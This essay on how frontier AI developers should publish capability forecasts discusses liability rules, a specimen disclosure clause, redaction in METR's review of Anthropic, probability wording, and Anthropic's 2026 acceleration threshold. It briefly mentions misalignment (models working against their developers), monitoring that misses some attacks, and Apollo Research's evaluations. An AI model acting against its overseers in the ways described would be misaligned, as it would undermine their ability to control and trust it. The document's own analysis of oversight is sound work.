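Amodei's proposed waiting period has a practical advantage here because it doesn't depend on anyone's probability estimate. It would also give outsiders time to read a report before the model helps build its successor. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day version. A regulator that receives a report on day 10 would have four days to respond, compared with at least 50 under the period Amodei wants in law.

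### Honest mistakes

A disclosure requirement should protect developers whose honest forecasts turn out to be wrong, because punishing errors in either direction makes forecasts worse. If a law fined developers whenever a dangerous ability arrived earlier than they had forecast, their safest response would be to forecast every ability for next year. If it fined them for false alarms instead, they would forecast everything for the distant future.

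An accurate forecast can be used in court against the developer that published it. For example, a developer might publish a 15% chance that its next model will help criminals break into old login systems, release the model, and then see those break-ins happen. The victims' lawyers will quote the 15% to show that the company knew of the danger. The company's own lawyers will have expected this, and might have asked it to write "may" instead of a number, or to publish a lower number.

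A disclosure requirement should not protect developers from lawsuits merely because they have filed their forecasts. With that protection, a company could publish a warning and do nothing about it. Amodei wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation. OpenAI's blueprint also opposes blanket safe harbours.

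It is better to protect developers only from penalties for inaccurate forecasts. The developer in the example would face no penalty for saying 15%, whatever happened, but a court could still ask what it did to prevent the break-ins. The developer would therefore still feel some pressure to publish a lower number. Comparing the published forecast with internal plans helps, because a company that planned its own security and staffing to match a falsely low forecast would mainly hurt itself.

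Concealment deserves much harsher punishment. Abaluck proposes that companies that deliberately hide information from the forecasters face major civil penalties, criminal liability, and loss of permission to train or release frontier models. Companies would pay a small fine and keep the information secret.

### A specimen clause

The following clause combines these choices. "Covered developer" means a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on computing for AI research and training, or one that the regulator has added by name.

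> **Specimen clause (author's illustration)**
>
> (1) Within 15 days after each quarter ends, a covered developer must publish the probability that any of its models, released or not, will pass each test on the Agency's list within 6, 12 and 24 months, assuming its current plans go ahead.
>
> (2) These must be the probabilities the developer uses in its own planning. The developer must also give the Agency, in confidence, its main assumptions and planned training runs.
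>
> (3) If a probability changes by 10 percentage points or more, the developer must publish the new one within 15 days.
>
> (4) The Agency's reviewer may inspect planning records and interview staff.
>
> (5) A developer breaks this rule if it publishes a probability it does not believe, but not if a forecast it made in good faith turns out wrong.

A developer that wants to comply without revealing anything could publish the same 40%, 50% and 60% for every test, which would look like honest uncertainty. Publishing 50% for every test and every period would look odd, since it implies that each ability will arrive within six months or not for at least two years.

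The clause deals with this fairly well. If the reviewer finds that managers have already scheduled a product around one of these abilities, the developer will struggle to show that it believed the 40% figure. The developer could stop writing its expectations down, but a company that spends billions of dollars on computing has to plan for something, and the reviewer can ask its staff what. The clause can't help if the developer really has no better idea, but in that case it has no private knowledge to reveal.

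The second attempt is harder to stop. Every quarter, the developer publishes a sincere forecast that a model has a 20% chance of passing a test of hacking ability, but it never runs the test on its newest internal model. That model may already be able to pass, but nobody in the company knows, so nobody has lied. This is Dye's problem again, and the clause as written allows it.

The requirement needs one more sentence: "The developer must run each listed test on its most capable model every quarter." Charnock and colleagues warn that demanding tests of this kind are hard to run reliably and use a lot of computing power, so the Agency should keep its list short.

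## How to write the public version: redaction and plain language

Once a developer has an honest forecast, someone has to write a version that outsiders can read. They first remove whatever the company considers too sensitive, then rewrite the rest for people who don't build AI models, and either step can make a good forecast useless.

### Grounds for redaction

Suppose Heron's developer estimates in an internal memo that there is a 35% chance criminals will have AI able to break into old login systems by the end of June 2028. In the same memo, the developer describes a training method that made Heron much better at hacking, and admits that the company's monitoring misses about one attack in six.

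Two of the reasons developers usually give for removing something are security and trade secrecy. Security is a good reason to cut the monitoring figure, because publishing it would encourage attackers. Trade secrecy is a good reason to cut the training method. Neither is a reason to cut the 35%, which is the only part the tax authority in the earlier example needed.

The third reason for redaction is to avoid speeding up rivals, and it is much harder to limit. If a company discloses that AI agents have sharply cut the time it takes to prepare training data, the public can infer that progress may accelerate, but rivals can also infer where to use their own agents. The better a piece of evidence explains why progress is fast, the more it helps both groups, so a company that applies this reason consistently will tend to remove its best evidence first.

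### Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the clearest example. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative but left METR's overall conclusions unchanged. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep rival developers from using its secrets to go faster.

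METR had two rights of its own. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and it could say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away the secret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what was missing, which leaves readers in this position:

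| Question | What METR could publish | What readers can't see |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The trend in benchmark scores, with its uncertainty | Key intermediate measures |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | A rough share, and a few remarks by staff | Estimates of algorithmic progress, and figures for each stage of training |
| Will it continue? | That METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months | Details of the possible bottlenecks |
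| What will the next models be able to do? | That Anthropic had shared forecasts of a future model's metrics | The forecasts |

METR didn't see everything either. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic held back information in a small number of cases and that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

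#### Whether Anthropic removed too much

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a better reason for redacting than commercial sensitivity. In a statement that Chan and Huamani reported, he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a road map, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing. Anthropic might also not have allowed the study without the right to redact. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

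Anthropic alone decided which details would speed up its rivals. It was also about to sell shares and had commercial reasons to hide the same details, so outsiders can't tell which cuts made the world safer and which only protected Anthropic's lead.

The redactions also distorted the debate that followed. In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he argued, the benchmark scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR's main reasons for its conclusion were in the material Anthropic had redacted, and the scores were just the part left in.

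Both of them could be right. METR may not quote some of the evidence for its conclusion, and Ord can't rebut what he hasn't seen, so the public argument is mostly about the weaker part of the case. Outsiders can use public data to help check how fast the models are improving. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, did this expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and came away convinced. But public data are little help in working out how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

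Readers who have to trust someone's judgement need to know more about that person's interests. METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR could have misread the evidence even if it was completely impartial. It wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. The public mainly lost the chance for another group to interpret the material differently.

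Anthropic's defence is most convincing for the estimates of algorithmic progress, because a rival could use them to decide which ideas to copy. It is weaker for the forecasts of a future model's scores, because a rival would learn almost nothing from them about how to build the model, though they might make the rival hurry.

### Ways to limit the loss

US courts have dealt with a similar problem over government secrets. A federal agency sued for documents can withhold some of them, but it normally has to list each withheld item with a description and the legal reason for withholding it. This practice dates from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision. The judge can also read the documents in private. METR's table resembles such a list, but no judge was involved. A developer could improve on the table by giving the reason for each cut, so that readers could see how many cuts protected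 security and how many protected trade secrets.

A document should also state near the top whether its conclusions depend on what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined AI agents inside four companies, has a good example of such a statement. It says that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, so readers can largely judge its argument as it stands. The November assessment began by warning that the missing material did matter to its conclusions, so readers should be less sure of them than METR's staff are.

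A range can hide an exact figure and still be useful. The tax authority should start replacing its login system now if the chance that criminals can break into it by mid-2028 is above 20%, because at 20% the expected cost of waiting six months (20% of $10 million) equals the $2 million that waiting saves. The authority would make the same decision if the developer published "30–40%" instead of 35%, but it couldn't decide from "10–60%", which includes values on both sides of 20%. A developer that knows roughly which decisions depend on its forecast can often choose a range that leaves them unchanged.

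Secrets also lose value with time. US officials who classify a document normally have to set a date or event for declassifying it. A developer could do the same, for example by publishing the evidence about a model once it has released one two generations newer. This would come too late for anyone planning around the original forecast, but outsiders could check whether the withheld evidence had supported the conclusions. A company that expects this check has less reason to exaggerate.

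Finally, a developer can let an outside reviewer see the unredacted text. This helps readers only if the reviewer can tell them about the redactions. In October 2025, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and addressed the redactions in its review.

OpenAI's November 2026 terms with Apollo Research, which is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, go further in one respect. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

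Apollo has less freedom with what employees tell it. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI could still call an embarrassing finding confidential. A third party would have to settle that dispute, and the published terms don't name one. For Anthropic, Mowshowitz suggests a blunter remedy, a congressional subpoena for METR's full report.

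#### Missing evidence without a redaction

A developer can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of the document instead of redacting it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of their results. METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate. A list of redactions should therefore also include evidence that the writer used but left out of the document.

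### How a summary can turn a close call into a clear answer

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, which according to Brinsa gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

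A doubling was Anthropic's own threshold for AI research, so a regulator would have cared a great deal about that last remark. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may well have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but readers would have thought the company was safely below the threshold when its own staff weren't sure. Anthropic could have added "though it may be" without revealing a trade secret.

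### Words and numbers for probability

Developers often replace a probability with a word such as "plausible" or "likely". In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by that phrase. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, so readers could not have known how likely the analysts thought an attack was.

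The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested such words on the public, using sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%.

In an experiment Budescu and colleagues published in 2014, more than 10,000 volunteers in 24 countries read eight of these sentences and estimated the probabilities the scientists had in mind. One group could look up the terms in the IPCC's table, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

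People tended to interpret "very likely" as a probability of around 70%. In general, they interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the scientists meant. Putting the numbers in the sentence moved people's estimates closer to the IPCC's definitions and helped them tell the terms apart. This pattern was very similar across the 17 languages in the study.

A developer should give the numerical probability beside a term such as "very likely" every time it uses one, because a definition at the back of the document isn't enough. If its staff see a 95% chance that a model will cross a threshold and it writes only "very likely", many readers will prepare for something much less certain.

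In an earlier experiment, published in 2009, Budescu's group found that people's interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. Views on AI probably have the same effect. A reader who thinks AI is mostly hype may take "likely" to mean 40%, while one who fears AI may take it to mean 90%.

#### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A press officer may worry that a wide range will make the company look incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested a similar worry in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020. Participants read facts and figures on topics such as immigration and global warming. Some saw a single number, while others saw a numerical range or a verbal warning that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment ran on the BBC News website, where readers saw different versions of a real article.

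People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A developer that wants to be believed should therefore write "between 1.3 and 3 times" rather than "about twice, though this is uncertain".

This evidence is reassuring but indirect. The experiments were about existing facts, such as the size of a population, not forecasts. Readers may also react differently to a company that profits from being believed. A small loss of trust can be good if readers had trusted the figure too much.

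### The plain-English rule for prospectuses

Since 1998, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies to write the cover pages, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in plain English. Companies must substantially follow six principles:

- short sentences
- definite, concrete, everyday words
- the active voice
- tables or bullet lists for complex material, where possible
- no legal jargon or highly technical business terms
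- no multiple negatives

The whole prospectus must also be clear, and under the rule companies should avoid vague boilerplate and frequent reliance on glossaries. In the preface to the Commission's accompanying handbook, the investor Warren Buffett says he writes his annual report as if he were talking to his sisters, who are intelligent but not experts in accounting or finance.

Buffett's advice would improve most system cards, but the six principles don't require a company to say how likely anything is. For example, Anthropic's "may imminently meet" is short, active and free of jargon, but it gave investors no idea of the odds. A plain-English rule for AI forecasts would need a seventh principle requiring a company to give a probability if it has one.

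### One statement for three readers

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains a good forecast to practise on. It describes as "plausible, as soon as early 2027" AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, and lists which ones. The list leaves out its company-wide security upgrade, which has a target date of 1 July 2027.

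Here are three possible rewrites in Anthropic's voice, invented for illustration:

| Reader | Rewrite | What it drops | Does the loss mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | "As soon as early 2027, our systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security, including energy, robotics, weapons and AI. We give no probability. We expect to have met most of our safety goals by then, but our company-wide security upgrade is due in July 2027." | The balance of power, and the list of safety goals | No. A specialist can look them up. |
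| Official | "As soon as early 2027, our AI could plausibly do the work of large expert teams, or greatly speed it up, in fields such as weapons, energy and robotics. This is an early date, and we don't give a most likely one. Our company-wide security upgrade is due in July 2027." | AI research, and the other safety goals | Yes, for AI research. Faster AI research could bring forward the dates for every other field. |
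| General reader | "As soon as early 2027, our AI might be able to do the work of large teams of top scientists, or make it much faster. We don't say how likely this is." | The fields, the danger and all the safety goals | Yes. A warning has become good news. |

The third version is the easiest to read and the most misleading, although every word of it is accurate. Anthropic chose those fields because fast progress in them could be dangerous, but a reader who isn't told this will probably think of new medicines. Adding one sentence would fix this: "In fields such as weapons development, such fast progress could be dangerous." The official's version needs only the words "and AI itself" after the list of fields.

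The original gives no probability, so none of these versions can either. If Anthropic has one, it could write, "We see a 15% chance of this by June 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028." (These numbers are invented too.) A general reader could understand that sentence, and it would not help a rival with methods.

A newspaper might well run the headline "Anthropic expects AI to replace scientists in early 2027". This would be wrong in at least four ways. Anthropic said only that the development was plausible. Early 2027 is when it might start to be possible. The systems might only speed up scientists' work. And even if they could automate a team's work, an employer would still have to decide whether to replace the team.

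### Common faults

The same few mistakes account for much of the damage. The examples in this table are invented:

| Fault | Internal forecast | Public version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range reduced to its midpoint | "Progress will be 1.3 to 3 times as fast." | "Progress will be about twice as fast." | A reader who had two years to prepare at the old pace now plans for 12 months. It could be 8 or 18. |
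| A condition left out | "If the new data centre opens in March, there is a 70% chance that Heron passes the test by December." | "There is a 70% chance that Heron passes the test by December." | The data centre opens in September, and readers don't know that the forecast has changed. |
| "Could" in place of a probability | "There is a 60% chance that Heron will help criminals break into old systems." | "Heron could help criminals break into old systems." | Readers take a probable event for a remote one. |
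| A target reported as an expectation | "We are aiming for December and have a one-in-three chance of making it." | "We expect to finish in December." | Customers plan around a date that the developer will probably miss. |
| An early date reported as the likely date | "There is a 10% chance by March 2027 and a 50% chance by 2029." | "Heron will pass the test in March 2027." | Nothing happens in March, and readers ignore the next warning. |

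Journalists will shorten whatever the developer publishes. METR gave its best estimate of Anthropic's pace in one sentence and the range, 1.3 to 3, in the next. Chan and Huamani reported the estimate of "around twice" and its restriction to well-specified tasks, but left out the range. The Indian Express opened with two years of progress in one year, but quoted the narrower statistical interval further down. Rodriguez gave the full range and the restriction, but not in the title.

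A writer can put the range, the date and the most important condition in the same sentence as the forecast, so that people who quote the forecast are less likely to leave them out. METR could have written that Anthropic was improving its models "1.3 to 3 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and most likely about twice as fast".

Before publishing, the developer should give the summary to someone who hasn't seen the internal forecast and ask them what the developer expects to happen, by when, how likely it is and what it depends on. If the answers differ from the internal forecast, the developer should revise the summary. A colleague given Anthropic's August report would probably have answered that the company was below its threshold, and the people who wrote the private version could have explained that they weren't so sure.

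## How to tell an informative summary from a reassuring one

Outsiders can't compare a public summary with the internal forecast behind it, but they can ask whether the developer would have published the same words if the facts had been worse. If so, the words are no evidence that the facts are good, even if the writer was sincere.

### Would it have read the same if the facts were worse?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the fictional model Heron has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Its developer then publishes a general assurance: "We take these risks seriously and are confident in our safeguards." Nearly every developer would write that in any case. Say it would do so 90% of the time if Heron had crossed the threshold and 95% of the time if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Heron has crossed is now:

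(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 29%

The reader has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the developer writes instead, "Heron completed 12 of the 200 tasks, and the threshold is 100," and lets outsiders repeat the test. It might publish such a figure 80% of the time if Heron hadn't crossed. If Heron had crossed, the developer could do so only by lying or by running the test badly, so perhaps 10% of the time:

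(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 5%

These numbers are illustrative, and another reader would choose different ones. The likelihood ratio is what matters, which is the probability of the text if Heron has crossed divided by its probability if Heron hasn't. It is about 0.95 for the assurance and 0.125 for the figure. A ratio near 1 barely changes a reader's estimate of whether Heron has crossed.

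The same numbers imply that readers should be more suspicious when a developer doesn't publish the figure. Its absence is 90% likely if Heron has crossed the threshold and only 20% likely if it hasn't, so it raises the reader's estimate that Heron has crossed from 30% to about 66%. But this holds only if the reader had good reason to expect the figure, because developers stay silent for many innocent reasons. If only 15% of developers below the threshold would publish it, and 5% of those above, its absence raises the estimate only from 30% to about 32%.

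A precise number can also have a ratio near 1. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei wrote in his November essay that delaying Anthropic's next model had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count could be high because the search was thorough or because poor security left more issues to find. Readers would need to know how many were serious, and how many Anthropic would have found in six weeks without a delay.

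The easiest way to apply the test is to imagine the worse situation in detail and try to write the company's summary for it. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic couldn't honestly have written this if its estimate had been 2.5, so readers learned that the estimate was below 2. But it could have written the same words with an estimate of 1.2 or 1.99, so readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to 2.

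### Seven more specific tests

Some kinds of sentence are hard to write when the facts are bad, so readers can check whether a summary includes them. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic because it publishes more than its rivals. Counting failed sentences would therefore favor a company that publishes nothing. Zinner compared the three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. The change in a risk rating comes from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the two accounts of a training delay come from techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*.

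| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Could the claim prove false? | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." (Anthropic's policy) | "We broadly expect to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks" (same policy) |
| Is there a baseline? | "around twice the rate they did between March 2024 and October 2025" (METR on Anthropic) | AI "has already been accelerating our research and development" (Anthropic's prospectus) |
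| Does it include adverse evidence? | Anthropic had "in the past not identified" an acceleration until afterwards (prospectus, 2 November) | "we may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards (prospectus, 26 October) |
| Can readers see the assumptions? | "experiment compute and labor are similarly important" (Cotra) | "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (prospectus, 10 November) |
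| Does it show what has changed? | Misalignment risk "went from 'very low' to 'low'" (ai.rud.is on the August report) | "We continue to assess the underlying data." (prospectus, 10 November) |
| Does it match what other audiences heard? | A training delay of "more than a month" for investors and "at least six weeks" for the public | "not yet by a factor of 2" in public; "plausible we do exceed this factor" in private |
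| Does anything happen if the claim fails? | "we will complete a full external review process" (policy, if a report meets two conditions) | Anthropic is "evaluating the implications" (prospectus, 10 November) |

The two sentences about adverse evidence come from the same paragraph of Anthropic's prospectus and were written a week apart. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise an acceleration only after the fact, which any company that relies on lagging measurements could write. In November, it added that this had already happened, which a company that had never been late to recognise an acceleration could not truthfully have written.

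Admitting a problem doesn't make a summary informative if the conclusion stays the same. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic essentially conceded his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged. A reader can check for this by deleting the admission and seeing whether the conclusion would have to change. If it wouldn't, the writer probably didn't use the admission to reach the conclusion.

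Cotra's assumption shows why it helps to see the working. She squared a two- to three-fold speed-up in algorithms to get a four- to nine-fold rise in labour. A reader who thinks experiments matter twice as much as labour can cube the speed-up instead and get an 8- to 27-fold rise. Anthropic's phrase about what it expects from future models includes no calculation that a reader could redo this way.

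To pass the test about other audiences, a summary has to match the facts the developer gave them, but not the tone. techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic described its training delay to investors as a commercial risk and later to the public as a safety measure. Both descriptions can be true of one delay, and the two accounts give consistent lengths for it. The blogger's better objection is that outsiders can't check the delay at all, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining begins. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is a sound use of a likelihood ratio, since the threat of a lawsuit makes Anthropic less likely to make the claim if it is false. The same claim is therefore stronger evidence in a prospectus than in an essay.

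### What style gives away

Style gives some information about a company's candour, but not enough to judge a single document by how it sounds, as many readers do. Researchers have tested this on large collections of corporate documents.

In 2008 the accounting researcher Feng Li published a study of more than 50,000 annual reports filed by US companies between 1994 and 2004. Li scored them with the Fog index:

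Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Companies with lower earnings wrote longer reports that were harder to read. Among profitable companies, those with more readable reports had more persistent profits. The pattern was clear across the whole sample, but the differences were small compared with the ordinary variation between reports. Companies may not have made their reports hard to read on purpose. Robert Bloomfield pointed out in a published response that bad news may take more explaining. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald later criticised the readability index because it counts words such as "company" and "management" as difficult, though investors understand them easily.

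The index can also give a better (lower) score to a less informative sentence. "We may imminently meet this threshold" has six words, one of them long, and scores about 9. An investor would learn far more from METR's sentence about Anthropic's doubled pace, which gives a date and a baseline and limits the claim to well-specified tasks, but that sentence has 29 words and scores at least 14.

Xuan Huang, Siew Hong Teoh and Yinglei Zhang studied tone in a 2014 paper on about 14,000 earnings press releases from 1997 to 2007. Since a company with good results should sound cheerful, they predicted the tone of each release from the company's results, risks and complexity, and measured how far the actual tone exceeded the prediction. Companies with unusually positive releases later had lower earnings and cash flow. Their share prices rose at the announcement and then fell over the next two quarters.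 An unusually positive tone was more common before share issues and takeovers, and at companies that had only just met an earnings target.

That last finding suggests reading most carefully when a developer reports that it is narrowly on the right side of a threshold. But the direction of the bias is less predictable for an AI developer, which may want investors to see fast progress and safety researchers to see slow progress. A reader could still use the method of comparing a summary's tone with the figures in the same document.

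Julia Bingler and colleagues measured specificity, which is closer to what a reader of risk reports needs. They trained a language model to find climate commitments in more than 14,000 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World share index. Their cheap talk index is the share of those commitments that lack specifics. It tended to be higher for companies that supported voluntary climate initiatives and lower for those whose investors had engaged them directly on climate. Companies with a higher index also tended to have faster growth in emissions.

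These are correlations, so nobody can conclude that vague wording caused the emissions or that pressing a company for detail would cut them. The index is easy to apply by hand, however. In Anthropic's policy, the company lists what it plans to do once AI can dramatically speed up research:

- complete "moonshot" research projects on security
- keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems
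- carry out systematic alignment assessments
- find ways around its own safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish risk reports on all this, with at least one external review

The records, the comparison with outsiders and the external review are specific enough for someone to notice if Anthropic hasn't done them. The other two of the five items aren't, so by a rough count the index is 40%. Another reader could reasonably judge the comparison with outsiders too vague, because Anthropic gives no way to measure it, and get 60%.

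### Anthropic's acceleration threshold, from August to November

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. In 2026, Anthropic, METR and Ajeya Cotra gave seemingly conflicting answers about whether this had happened.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered models as of 15 July, the earliest date its policy allowed. Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Much of the report does well on the seven tests. Anthropic explained how it had changed the threshold since its February report. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical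 and biological misuse.

According to ai.rud.is, the developer was less confident about automated research than it had been in February, partly because its models had saturated its best tests, meaning they passed them almost completely. If both a very good research assistant and a full replacement for a researcher would get top marks, then top marks are not evidence for one over the other (the likelihood ratio is 1).

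So Anthropic had to rely heavily on its estimate of the pace. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speed-up of 2025, but Zinner quotes its belief that its models were "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" since then. That nearly concedes the threshold's condition about causes, which requires only that automation plausibly made a substantial contribution. Anthropic stayed below the threshold because its estimate of the pace was less than 2. METR later calculated the figure as 1.97 from the private version.

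On 2 November, in its amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The phrase fails the first test in the table, because no event could prove it false. It still told readers something, since a company far from the threshold would hardly write it. Suppose a reader had given Anthropic a 50% chance of being far below, 30% of being close and 20% of having crossed. If Anthropic would write the phrase 5%, 60% and 50% of the time in those situations, the chances become 8%, 59% and 33%. The reader can nearly rule out "far below", but is scarcely better at telling "close" from "crossed". (These numbers are illustrative too.)

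Three days later METR published its review of the August section on automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not. The two organisations mostly agreed about July, but METR objected that the public version sounded more certain than the evidence allowed.

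On 6 November Cotra concluded from METR's separate assessment of the pace in October that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted text, and she told her readers that the redactions included the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. She was also writing about a later date than the August report, so she could be right even if Anthropic was right in July.

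METR's main figure of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, doesn't settle whether the true ratio is above 2. If we treat the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it is above 2 is very roughly 35% to 55%, depending on where we centre the curve. The rest of the disagreement comes from two parts of Anthropic's definition.

Anthropic compares its current pace with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations before AI helped much. METR compared the current pace with the average before October 2025. If the fastest sustained pace was 1.2 times that average, a ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.6 (1.9/1.2), which weakens Cotra's case.

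The words "observe or expect" favour Cotra. Anthropic doesn't specify how far ahead it has to look. If it has to look only a few weeks ahead, a company with an estimate just below 2 in July could reasonably answer no. If it has to look a year ahead, and AI is contributing more each quarter, it is hard to see how the answer could have been no in August. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by stating the period.

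On 10 November, Anthropic announced in the next amendment that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. It also removed the statement that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who followed Anthropic's safety publications but didn't read its share prospectus would have missed the most important change in its safety status that year.

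#### What meeting the threshold changes

Anthropic promises in its policy to get a full external review whenever a risk report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. The reviewers would see nearly everything and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. This is the strongest consequence attached to the threshold for automated research, but it may not apply yet. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that it concludes has crossed that threshold. It has announced that the company met the threshold by expectation, but that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, didn't meet it. The policy's wording therefore allows Anthropic either to argue that no model is highly capable, or to decide that its unreleased models are and start the review.

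The other visible changes, the training delay and the 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve future ones, are hard to connect with the announcement. Anthropic told investors about the delay on 26 October, two weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold, and Amodei described both steps as part of his effort to slow the whole field. They may be good policy, but they aren't evidence that meeting the threshold changes what Anthropic does.

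Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of the pace in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. On 30 November The Straits Times was still citing METR's figure. The most useful details in Anthropic's analysis would be its central estimate with a range, the period it treats as the fastest before AI, how far ahead it means by "expect", and which future models it has in mind. A statement only that the company has met the threshold would add nothing to what readers could find in the prospectus.

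### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed three sections of Anthropic's risk reports. Each time it agreed with the company's conclusion about the overall risk but criticised how Anthropic had supported or presented it.

Anthropic's February report put the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research at "very low". METR reviewed the report in May and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had to rely only on Anthropic's evidence. It objected to the staff survey that was central to Anthropic's case. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. That possibility was the subject of the argument in the autumn.

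METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field in the months since its release. Somebody would probably have noticed if the model could do this, so the lack of reports was informative in a way that the survey wasn't. A lack of public reports is evidence only for released models, because outsiders can't observe a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. If the company's report makes a weak argument about an unreleased model, this evidence isn't available to support it.

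Suspicious readers can also misread the February case. A reader who finds that an assurance is empty should return to what they believed before reading it, which was 30% in the Heron example. Raising that estimate to 90% because the company argued badly is the same kind of mistake as lowering it to 5% because the company sounded confident.

The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model works against its developers of its own accord. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the August report, without the wider access Anthropic has since promised evaluators. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm.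 They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

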